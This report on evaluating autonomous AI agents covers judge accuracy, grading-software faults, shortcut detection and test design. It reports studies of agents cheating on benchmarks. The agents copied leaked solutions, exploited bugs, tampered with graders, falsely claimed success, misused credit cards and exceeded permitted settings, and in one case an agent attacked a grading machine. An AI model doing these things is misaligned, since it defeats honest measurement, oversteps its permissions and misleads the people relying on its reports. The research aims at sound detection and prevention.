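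They tested some models both as direct judges, which received the whole run at once, and as judges with tools, which worked inside a coding harness such as Codex and could search the action log and open screenshots. The table gives results on the 528 hard items, with the share of correct runs accepted and the share of wrong runs rejected in brackets.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy with tools | Balanced accuracy as a direct judge |
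|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% (71.8 / 90.0) | 68.6% (56.4 / 80.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% (65.6 / 89.7) | 77.4% (70.0 / 84.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% (76.7 / 75.4) | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.4% (75.3 / 65.4) | 77.6% (93.8 / 61.5) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% (67.4 / 71.1) | 66.5% (85.9 / 47.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.8% (61.7 / 31.9) | 60.1% (63.0 / 57.1) |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7, probably because a judge with tools has to find the relevant evidence itself. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run, while Gemma 4 31B opened only one. But the judges without tools also received shrunken screenshots, some merged four to an image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

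A judge's accuracy also depends on its harness. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex but only 51.2% in OpenHands, which is close to guessing. A developer who reports the judge model without the harness omits a factor that can change accuracy by 20 points.

Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tasks, and they are as hard to judge as these. GPT-5.5 with tools would pass

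0.5 × 0.718 + 0.5 × 0.100 ≈ 0.41

or 41% of its runs. Qwen 3.6 27B as a direct judge would pass about 66%, even though its balanced accuracy is only three points lower.

Side effects remained the hardest failures to identify. In one run, the person completed the requested project update but also posted a message to a channel for the whole staff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the run and labeled the problem a harmful side effect in 24% of such cases, and no other judge did so in more than 12%. These figures understate how often the judges rejected such runs, because a judge got no credit if it rejected a run but called the problem a misunderstanding.

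### Swapped instructions and real failures

In most collections of agent runs, a judge can classify many runs correctly without checking the instruction, because failed runs tend to be longer and the agent often repeats itself. AgentHorizon avoids this problem by swapping instructions, so the correct and wrong runs show the same kind of competent work. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B passed about 99% of both the correct and the wrong runs. The recordings evidently contain few clues about which runs are wrong, so a judge has to compare the work with the request to score well.

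The same design leaves out many of the failures of real agents, because the people in the recordings didn't get stuck in loops, crash or drift away from the task. Judges may find those failures easier to detect, in which case AgentHorizon underestimates how well judges would do in practice.

It could also make them look better, because the recordings contain only screenshots and actions, with no written reasoning and no final message claiming success. Such claims misled judges in AgentRewardBench and WebVoyager. The Universal Verifier found between 0.4 and 1.1 false or invented claims per run when it graded Fara-7B and GPT-5. A judge could do well on AgentHorizon and still accept an agent's false claim about a purchase.

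The correct runs are also unusually clear-cut, because reviewers removed 327 of the 850 original successes after failing to resolve doubts about them, even though professional annotators had made each recording specifically to carry out its instruction. Real runs include many such doubtful cases, and a success rate has to count them. Lù and colleagues also didn't measure how often independent people agree on the remaining items, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-5.5's 80.9%.

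The judges in the table all date from April 2026 or earlier, and current models may do better. A developer choosing a judge could use AgentHorizon to check whether the judge notices a violated requirement. The developer would also need labelled runs by the agent under test, which include the mistakes and claims that agent makes.

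## When does a passing score not mean that the agent did the task?

An agent can pass without doing the task as intended, even if the grader applies its criteria perfectly. The agent may have found the answer instead of working it out, or broken a rule to reach the right result. Faults in the software that runs the test can also make a failed run pass or a successful run fail.

### Faults in the measuring software

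The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public leaderboard intended to standardise agent testing. Its maintainers ran nine models on the airline tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with two harnesses, one specific to the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general harness scored 13 points lower, so a reader might have concluded that general agents are worse at specialised work.

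In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced the gap between the specialised and general harnesses' scores to the grading software, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general harness often sent a closing message and stopped, which didn't count as an ending, so the software stored a zero without grading the run. It graded 98% of the specialised harness's runs but only 51% of the general one's. When Liu graded the rest by the same rule, the general harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the two harnesses were tied.

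Not all of that increase reflects completed work. Most of it came from tasks that only require looking something up, which the benchmark passes whenever the database is left unchanged, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. But in 23 of the ungraded runs on those tasks, the agent had made the correct change and the leaderboard had recorded a failure.

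HAL also counted the cost of some model calls twice. The reported cost was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For one set of fifty airline tasks, HAL reported a cost of $149.98 instead of $74.99, and both figures look plausible. Because the error did not affect every run equally, it distorted the cost comparison between agents.

The saved trajectories had another fault. The grader replays the correct solution to work out what the final database should look like, and in 68% of 2,334 airline records, the replayed actions ended up in the list of the agent's actions. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list contained the complete correct sequence. An auto-rater that relied on such a list would be grading actions the agent never took.

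The largest change in scores came from tau2-bench's tool for grading old runs with new code. The tool identifies one of the benchmark's modes by checking for a single agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the tool rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The tool printed warnings about individual calls, but it gave no error and still produced a score.

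Even a correct update can change a ranking. When tau2-bench's maintainers fixed the grader for the banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers announced the change and published the scores from before and after it, which Liu considers good practice.

Liu proposes five cheap checks:

- Report the share of runs that the grader actually graded. A reader who sees "30% success, 51% graded" knows that something is wrong.
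- Count each model call's cost once, and publish the ratio of the raw total to the corrected one. A ratio of exactly 2 points to a bug.
- Label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.
- Name the version of the grader and tasks behind each score. When regrading old runs, list the changes, and stop if too many replayed tool calls return something different.
- Put a list of known errors inside the downloadable archive, because a notice on a website won't reach people who already have the files.

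Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such faults are, but both are well maintained, so less carefully maintained ones may well have them too. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three faults on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but as of early November 2026 they had not changed the published numbers.

### Passing by a shortcut

The measuring software can work as designed and still pass an agent that took a shortcut. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the solution doesn't reflect the ability that the task was meant to test. They treat an unearned pass as cheating only if there is evidence of three things:

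1. The agent got around the evaluation or misrepresented its work.
2. It did so knowingly.
3. This affected the grade, or the agent meant it to.

For example, one agent looked up a published solution and copied details from it, which met all three conditions. Another wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. Its pass was also unearned, but it showed no sign of trying to fool the grader, so Luo and colleagues blamed the task or the grader. A developer would respond to the first case by blocking access to the solution, and to the second by clarifying the task or fixing the grader.

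On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, cheating became more common in successive models and then fell. The share of passed tasks with at least one cheating run rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the fall was in one shortcut, finding a reference solution that the test's designers had left accessible.

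The newest models may have cheated less because they had fewer opportunities, so the fall in cheating doesn't show that they are more honest. Luo and colleagues used existing runs in which access to the network and to earlier versions of the code could differ. Changes in which tasks the models passed explain little of the fall, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

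Blocking a shortcut can be difficult. Luo and colleagues closed one route to some withheld material, and repeating the earlier agent's steps no longer worked, but a new run found a second copy. They therefore recommend letting agents attempt the repaired task afresh. In a robotics task, three models had passed by retrieving a published description. After a repair blocked access to it, only one of nine new attempts succeeded, so the original passes were poor evidence of the models' ability.

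Such weaknesses are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws.

### How reliable are the cheating detectors?

Many verdicts about cheating come from auto-raters. Luo and colleagues first use code to search for warning signs, then have a model judge the run. A second model challenges the verdict, and if the two disagree, a third model decides.

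To test this procedure, two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, cheating and other unearned passes. They agreed on 31 (kappa 0.54), and the procedure matched them on all 31. That is encouraging, but it covers only the runs that people found clear. On the other eight, the same researcher was always stricter. Some of the uncertainty is therefore about what should count as cheating, and a better model can't resolve that.

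A judge also needs more than the trajectory. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model only the task, the trajectory and the recorded outcome. The model missed 65% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of legitimate ones, which is worse than guessing. A trajectory shows what the agent tried, but it may not show whether the attempt affected the score. Luo and colleagues' judges also received the agent's submission and the grader's output. A stronger model may also help, since *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor is better at distinguishing cheating from honest failure.

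### Planting a shortcut on purpose

A tester who plants a shortcut knows what to look for, so code can often check whether the agent used it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. The agent had a simulated file system containing, for example, a hidden answer or a game program with a bug. Code flagged any run in which the agent opened the answer or exploited the bug, so no model had to judge the run. Across twelve models, the average rate of shortcut use ranged from 8.5% of three-game series for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

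*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data for three tasks. In each task, the agent had to improve a prediction program's score on a public test. The shortcut raised this score but was useless on a hidden test. In two tasks, the agent could also make real progress. In the third, the labels were random, so the correct conclusion was that there was nothing to learn.

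The judges decided that the agent had exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The rate ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, and five of the seven agents were above 50%. In half of the runs, the instructions prohibited relying on leaked data or other flaws in the benchmark. This lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, but the rates for most of the other models did not change significantly.

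BAITBENCH still relies on model judges, but their job is easier because they receive the hidden test score. On the two prediction tasks with a real pattern to learn, every run they flagged had a program that did worse on the hidden test than on the public one. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of all runs. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25 cases that people had also labelled, which were mostly chosen for their difficulty. The judges disagreed most on the task with random labels (kappa 0.52), where a small gain on the public test could be luck.

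Some of these runs would not count as cheating by Luo and colleagues' definition, because BAITBENCH also counts ordinary optimisation that produces a misleading score, even if the agent did not intend to mislead anyone. An agent told to get the lowest error might use a pattern in the data in good faith. But in 59% of the runs that both judges flagged, another model found that the agent had described the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. Runs with an explicit rule against such shortcuts are also harder to excuse.

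### Planted shortcuts and ordinary use

The rate at which a model takes planted shortcuts depends heavily on the shortcut. This table compares four models that appear in both studies:

| Model | BAITBENCH | Games: hidden answer | Games: bug | Games: opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 1.8% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |
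| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% |

Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes shortcuts most often on BAITBENCH, but it never read its opponent's instructions in the games. Kimi K2.5 takes shortcuts least often on BAITBENCH but exploits bugs most often. The game figures come from small samples and count series of three games instead of single runs, but these differences are too large to dismiss. How often a model takes one shortcut is a poor guide to how often it will take another.

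Machine checking doesn't establish an agent's intent either. In Roth and colleagues' main test, the instructions told agents to follow the rules of the game but didn't forbid them to open other files, so an agent that opened the hidden answer may have just been looking around.

To estimate how often shortcuts happen in ordinary use, a developer would need three numbers:

share of runs with a shortcut = share of tasks that offer one × chance that the agent finds it × chance that it then uses it

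A planted test fixes the first number, the share of tasks that offer a shortcut, usually at 100%. If only 5% of a company's tasks offered shortcuts like BAITBENCH's, and agents used them 57% of the time, agents would use a shortcut in about 3% of runs. The other two numbers may also differ, because real shortcuts can be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Prasad and colleagues call their result a lower bound on how often agents pursue such strategies when they are available. That bound doesn't apply to ordinary work. In their preliminary runs on a research task with no planted shortcut, five agents showed no cheating, even under pressure to get good results. But the runs were few, and the task had strict instructions.

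*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use, with multi-step tasks such as data processing and log analysis. Thaman set up the tests as many public benchmarks do, without adding deliberate weaknesses. The shortcuts included using information that wasn't part of the task, skipping required steps and tampering with what the test measured. Across 13 models, most from 2024 and 2025, the rate of shortcut-taking ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

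The detector applied fixed rules to the logs. In a manual check, 47 of 50 flagged runs contained a shortcut, and none of 50 unflagged runs did. But if the detector missed a shortcut in 3% of unflagged runs, a sample of 50 would still include no missed shortcuts about one time in five, and the true average rate of shortcuts would be about 9% instead of the reported 6.5%. Thaman therefore treats the results as lower bounds.

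Stricter test conditions, such as limiting file access and protecting the grader, cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss of successful work. However, all 13 models took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, even though these offered the same opportunities for them. A low shortcut rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

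### The right result, with rules broken

A check of the final database can also pass an agent that broke the company's rules or misled the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined tau-bench runs by three models. A GPT-5 judge received the transcript, the company's policy and information about the correct solution. It assessed whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A run that tau-bench had passed still counted as a success only if it met all six conditions.

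| Model | Retail success rate, before → after | Airline success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one condition. The ranking also changed, with Mistral Large 3 dropping from second to third in retail.

These percentages include successes in which the agent did nothing forbidden. In the airline runs, only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, were breaches of policy. Many of the rest were false statements, such as a misdescribed refund rule or an invented flight detail. These can harm a customer, but Cao and colleagues' method gives a minor misstatement the same weight as an unauthorised refund.

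The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes the judge had disqualified, and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the disqualifications for each model. This shows that the judge rarely raised false alarms, although the reviewers knew it had flagged every run, which may have influenced them. They didn't report a similar review of the successes the judge had cleared, so nobody knows how many violations it missed.

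Some of the disputed successes came from faults in the test. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to carry out the action, but the run could still pass by accident.

### Checking a recorded pass

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, combine several of these checks in a proposal from October 2026. Their method leaves the original score in place and reports four further results beside it:

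1. It runs the benchmark's grader again on the saved output, to find out whether the pass holds.
2. It traces the values in the answer back through the record. If a correct value has no visible source, a model judges whether the task required the agent to compute it.
3. It compares the agent's claim of success with the regraded outcome.
4. It has the agent repeat the task five times, and checks whether the results stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

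Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, met all four conditions. Some of the other passes may still be genuine. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 failed the fourth condition because the results changed between runs. This is evidence of unreliability, not cheating, since an agent that succeeds once in five attempts may have done the task properly that time. The first condition also excludes passes on tasks whose grader can't be rerun offline.

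The method depends less on auto-raters than most cheating detectors do. The first and fourth checks, which use fixed rules, account for 50 of the 65 rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. The first check does, however, use a model to classify the grader's requirements in advance.

The second check's flags are reliable, but it can miss invented answers. Sediqin and colleagues reviewed all 63 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol that the check had flagged on Agents' Last Exam, and confirmed every verdict. They then inserted correct answers into runs that the check had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which the record appeared to show a computation.

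Reporting the four results separately is more useful than giving a single verdict of "trusted" or "not trusted". If a pass is unstable, the developer needs more runs, but if an answer has no visible source, someone needs to read the record.

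## How should a test of a highly autonomous agent be designed?

A tester can prevent many misleading scores by making the right decisions before any agent runs. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent can prepare its monthly sales report from a spreadsheet, a refunds database and a document template, then email the report to a manager. Testers face the same decisions with any long task that an agent does on its own.

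### State the claim

A test should check a specific claim, such as that this model, in this harness, can prepare and send the company's monthly sales reports without supervision, gets at least 90% of them right, and changes and sends nothing else. "The agent is good at office work" is too vague to test.

Most later choices follow from that sentence. Because the claim covers monthly reports in general, the test needs a few dozen of them, covering different months, regions and data faults. "Without supervision" means that nobody corrects the agent during a run. "Nothing else" means that the tester has to check the report and also look for side effects.

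In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe two conditions a score must meet to support such a claim. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns both conditions into specific questions and adds a section on reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in reporting in all ten.

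In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) argues that tasks should reflect work with real business value, that experts in the field should write or specify them, and that they should be about as hard as the best current agents can manage. The advice about difficulty suits a leaderboard, because tasks that every agent passes don't help rank the agents. A company deciding whether to use an agent should keep easy tasks in the test, because otherwise the success rate won't reflect how the agent performs on the company's ordinary work.

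### Write a task that people can agree on

"Send Dana the October numbers" is how a manager might ask, but it leaves a lot open. Should the agent subtract refunds? Does a refund issued in November for an October sale count? The company may also employ two Danas. As Anthropic points out, two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in edge cases. A clearer instruction would be:

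"Fill in the regional report template with October sales minus refunds issued in October, in euros. Save it as a PDF in the Reports folder and email it to Dana Ruiz in Finance. Do not change the source data."

The tester can check this wording by having two accountants do the task separately. If their totals differ, the instruction or the data needs fixing. The tester can leave some tasks ambiguous on purpose, but then the agent should ask for clarification, and the grader has to reward it for asking.

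An agent may behave oddly if its instructions leave out a requirement. For *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks that each give an agent an hour to repair a fault in running business software, such as a chat service or an online shop. In an early version, they forgot to tell the agent what to submit, and Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading machine and ran its own code on it.

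Tasks that the agent should refuse need particular care, because an agent that does nothing can pass them. In tau-bench, an agent can pass these tasks by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. The sales test would have the same flaw if one variant took the refunds database offline and the grader only checked that no report went out. The grader should also require a message telling the user which data is missing.

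### Fix the environment, permissions and budget

Every run should start from the same snapshot of the machine, with the same files, the same versions of the applications, a private mail server and a clock set to a fixed date, such as 3 November. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether the tester clears everything left over from earlier runs, keeps the answers out of the agent's reach and freezes the environment at release. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, broke the first two rules by leaving the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Fu and colleagues start a fresh set of servers for every run and block the websites where an agent could find the applications' source code.

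The agent should have the same permissions in the test that it will have at work, inside a copy of the office where mistakes do no harm. If the mail server accepts messages only to Dana, for example, the test can't show whether the agent would have emailed the report to the wrong person. In Incident-Arena, agents changed a setting that the task didn't permit them to change in 448 of 1,948 failed runs. Fu and colleagues could count these runs only because the agents had access to those settings.

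Limits on steps, time and spending, such as 150 steps, one hour and $5 per run, can decide the result of a test. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide that appeared in November 2026, describes an audit of Terminal-Bench in which changing the harness while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time per task, so much of it seems to have come from the time limit rather than from a difference in ability. In Incident-Arena, about a quarter to a third of GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's failures were runs that ran out of time or steps before the model declared the job finished. For most other models, the share was under a tenth. A tester should tell the agent its limits and report runs that hit a limit separately from wrong answers.

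### List what must not change, then choose the graders

A tester can more easily list what may change than everything that may not. In this example, the agent may create one PDF and one working document and send one message. The applications also update caches and lists of recent files by themselves, so the tester has to run them without an agent and add those changes to the list. Code then compares snapshots of the files, database and mailboxes from before and after the run, and treats any difference not on the list as a side effect.

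The comparison should happen twice, once when the agent finishes and again some minutes later, in case the agent scheduled a second email. Incident-Arena's graders similarly use two sets of checks. One measures speed and errors for three minutes under fresh traffic. The other restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair holds, that protected data is intact and that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. In 782 of the failed runs, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but didn't hold after the service was restarted or the fault was triggered again.

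The report test needs a mix of code and narrow questions for a model:

| Requirement | Grader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dana received exactly one message, with the report attached | Code | Mail server |
| Every regional total is correct to the nearest euro | Code | Text of the PDF |
| The chart is legible and its labels match the table | Model, two yes/no questions | Images of the pages |
| The agent didn't open the payroll folder | Code | Harness log |
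| The agent's closing message is true | Model | The message and the results of the code checks |
| Nothing changed that wasn't on the list | Code | Snapshots |

The first three rows concern the result, the next two the agent's conduct, and the last one side effects. A run passes only if it meets all six criteria, but the tester should also publish the outcome for each row separately, because getting a total wrong and looking at the payroll need different fixes.

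Models are poorly suited to answering general questions about an agent's conduct. When Fu and colleagues had four models look for signs of cheating in the same 2,272 runs, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% of them and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. The tester should check a model's answers against human labels, even for the narrow questions in the table.

### Test the test

Before running any agent, the tester should feed the graders some runs whose correct verdict is known:

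1. A script that carries out the reference solution should pass.
2. An agent that does nothing should fail.
3. A correct report made by an unusual route, such as a short program instead of the spreadsheet application, should pass.
4. A correct report that also went to the whole company should fail.
5. A report with the right grand total but two regions swapped should fail.
6. A closing message that claims success, with no email sent, should fail.

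Fu and colleagues run the first two checks on all 20 tasks in every experiment, so they notice if a grader stops working. They also tried a version of the sixth check on a modified task, in which a hidden process restored the fault about once a second so that no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs, usually because its own test happened to run before the fault returned, and the graders rejected all 11.

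The fifth check matters because an agent can get the right number without doing the analysis properly. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, the Hugging Face guide that PyTorchKR summarises, Ghosh (2026) builds a test in which an agent must fit curves to the peaks in each laser measurement of graphene and report a ratio that indicates defects. A shortcut script that read off the heights of the peaks, without fitting any curves, got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the final version also checks the fitted values for each peak.

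After the first real runs, someone should read the records. In the graphene test, the open model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. It produced no results file in 11 of those runs and had bad fits in only two, so someone who saw only the failure count could have mistaken the problem for weak data analysis. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that a model-assisted search of the logs from 21,730 runs found agents looking up the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and misusing credit cards when booking flights.

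### Scoring by subgoals

An agent that never finds the spreadsheet and one that finishes the report but can't attach it both fail the task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such runs by scoring desktop agents on subgoals. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. The sales report task might have subgoals for the sales total, the refunds, the completed template, the PDF and the email.

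People then labelled the steps of recorded runs, which took between 5 and 20 hours per task. For each step, the annotator answered up to four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal feasible?
3. If so, does this step make progress towards it?
4. Does this step complete it?

A reviewer labelled the same run independently before discussing it with the annotator, which gives a human standard to compare the model judges against. The table shows agreement with the human labels (macro-F1, out of 100). The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

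| Question | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Complete | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent is working on and whether it has finished. It is much worse at recognising that a subgoal is impossible. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in only 5.1%. Part of the difficulty is that an option that seems not to exist may be in a menu the agent hasn't opened.

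Over whole runs, the judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second person. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $15 and was right 91.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues could use only OpenAI's models for this, because the others they tried couldn't accept hundreds of screenshots in one request.

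With this judge, Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 74.8%. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the subgoals overall, 93.1% compared with 86.7%. If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, GPT-5.6 Sol had typically finished about 70% of the work in the tasks it failed, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 40%. A company whose staff can finish an incomplete report might therefore prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its pass rate is slightly lower. (GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so some favouritism is possible.)

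The step labels also show how agents waste effort, which a final pass or fail does not. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one task but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 stopped after an average of 9.5 steps, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for 39.8. MiniMax M3 often missed the buttons it was trying to click, and only 39% of its clicks made progress.

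The pass rates are less precise than they look. A task with nine subgoals needs nine correct verdicts, so a judge that is right on 94% of subgoals will still misjudge a fair number of whole tasks. With 305 tasks, a difference of two or three percentage points between models could also be due to chance.

### Don't prescribe the route

Subgoals can end up requiring one particular method. OSWorld-Pro assigns each subgoal a specific application, and some refer to particular menu options. An agent that produced the same PDF from the command line could lose credit for skipping steps it didn't need. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that computer tasks often have several valid approaches. A safer subgoal describes a state, such as "the correct refund total is in the report", and lets the agent reach it in any way the rules allow.

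Incident-Arena shows how badly grading an agent against a fixed path can work. Each task has a reference solution of a few actions, and Fu and colleagues had usable action logs for 2,967 runs. The agent passed 73 of the 1,329 runs in which it missed at least one reference action, and failed 672 of the 1,638 in which it carried out all of them, often because it later did something else that caused damage. A grader that checked only for the reference actions would have misjudged 745 runs, or a quarter of the total.

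A tester should check for a specific step if the user would object to the agent skipping it, even when the result looks right. For example, if company policy requires approval before a report goes outside the company, the tester should check for that approval as a rule of conduct.

### Repeat every task

A company that receives a report every month cares whether the agent will succeed every time. Tau-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Anthropic's post on its "think" tool, as quoted in *Evaluation*, a collection of bookmarks, calls pass^k the benchmark's primary metric. The more common pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it makes sense when someone will check the attempts and pick a good one.

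Suppose agent A has a 0.9 chance of success on every task, and agent B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 90%. For eight attempts,

pass^8 for A = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

pass^8 for B = 0.9 × 1⁸ + 0.1 × 0⁸ = 0.90

Agent B is much easier to work with than Agent A, which might fail on any report, because the company can find out which reports Agent B can't do and give those to a person.

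To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task with c successes, the tester calculates the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent passes 9 of 10 runs, half of the possible sets of five include the failure, so pass^5 is 0.50. Simply raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 0.59, and this shortcut is too high on average when there are few runs.

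Incident-Arena uses the shortcut, with 15 runs per task for each of these models, so its figures may be somewhat too high:

| Model | Average success | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% | 13.8% |

If GPT-6 Astra had a 59% chance of passing each task, its pass^5 would be only about 7%. Its actual pass^5 is much higher because it passed all 15 runs on three tasks and none on four others. GPT-6 Sol has a higher average than GPT-5.6 Sol but a lower pass^5, so the choice of measure can change a ranking. These differences are uncertain because the test has only 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's average runs from 43% to 74%.

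Many agents failed despite finding the right repair. Of the 672 failed runs that included every reference action, 340 failed only because the service hadn't recovered. The fault had often left a backlog or damaged records for the agent to clear up. Most of the other runs failed a safety check, for example because the agent raised a limit too far after fixing it. Among eight models with five reasoning settings, going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and multiplied the cost by 2.3.

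Results are also unstable on tasks that don't involve servers. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

Their figures can help a tester divide a limited budget between more tasks and more repeats. The variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. With T tasks and n runs of each, the variance of the average score is about

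(0.143 + 0.040 ÷ n) ÷ T

Suppose the company can do 200 runs. Five runs on each of 40 reports would give a margin of error of about 12 points, while one run on each of 200 reports would give about 6. Adding reports is therefore better than adding repeats for estimating the average success rate. But one run per report can't show whether the agent is like A or like B. A sensible compromise is to run every report once and repeat a random sample of them.

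The tester also has to decide in advance what justifies discarding a run. Fu and colleagues set rules before the experiment that let them repeat a run only if their own infrastructure or the harness failed. Without such rules, testers are tempted to find a technical excuse to discard every surprising failure.

### Compare the agent with people

The agent's success rate should be compared with that of people doing the same work, because 90% is impressive if accountants manage 80% but worrying if they manage 99.9%. The company should have several of its staff prepare the same reports as the agent, with the same environment and instructions, and record their success rate, any side effects of their work and how long they take. Their successes also confirm that the tasks are solvable.

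*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that build agents and found that only 39% compared their agents with an alternative such as existing software or human work, while 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Such comparisons can also change how a score should be interpreted. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test of database repair in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the systems and the best automated method 17.9%. Because humans could repair most of the systems, impossible tasks don't explain the low automated score.

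Human working time also gives a scale for difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports the length of task that an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. One way to estimate this time horizon is to fit a curve such as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

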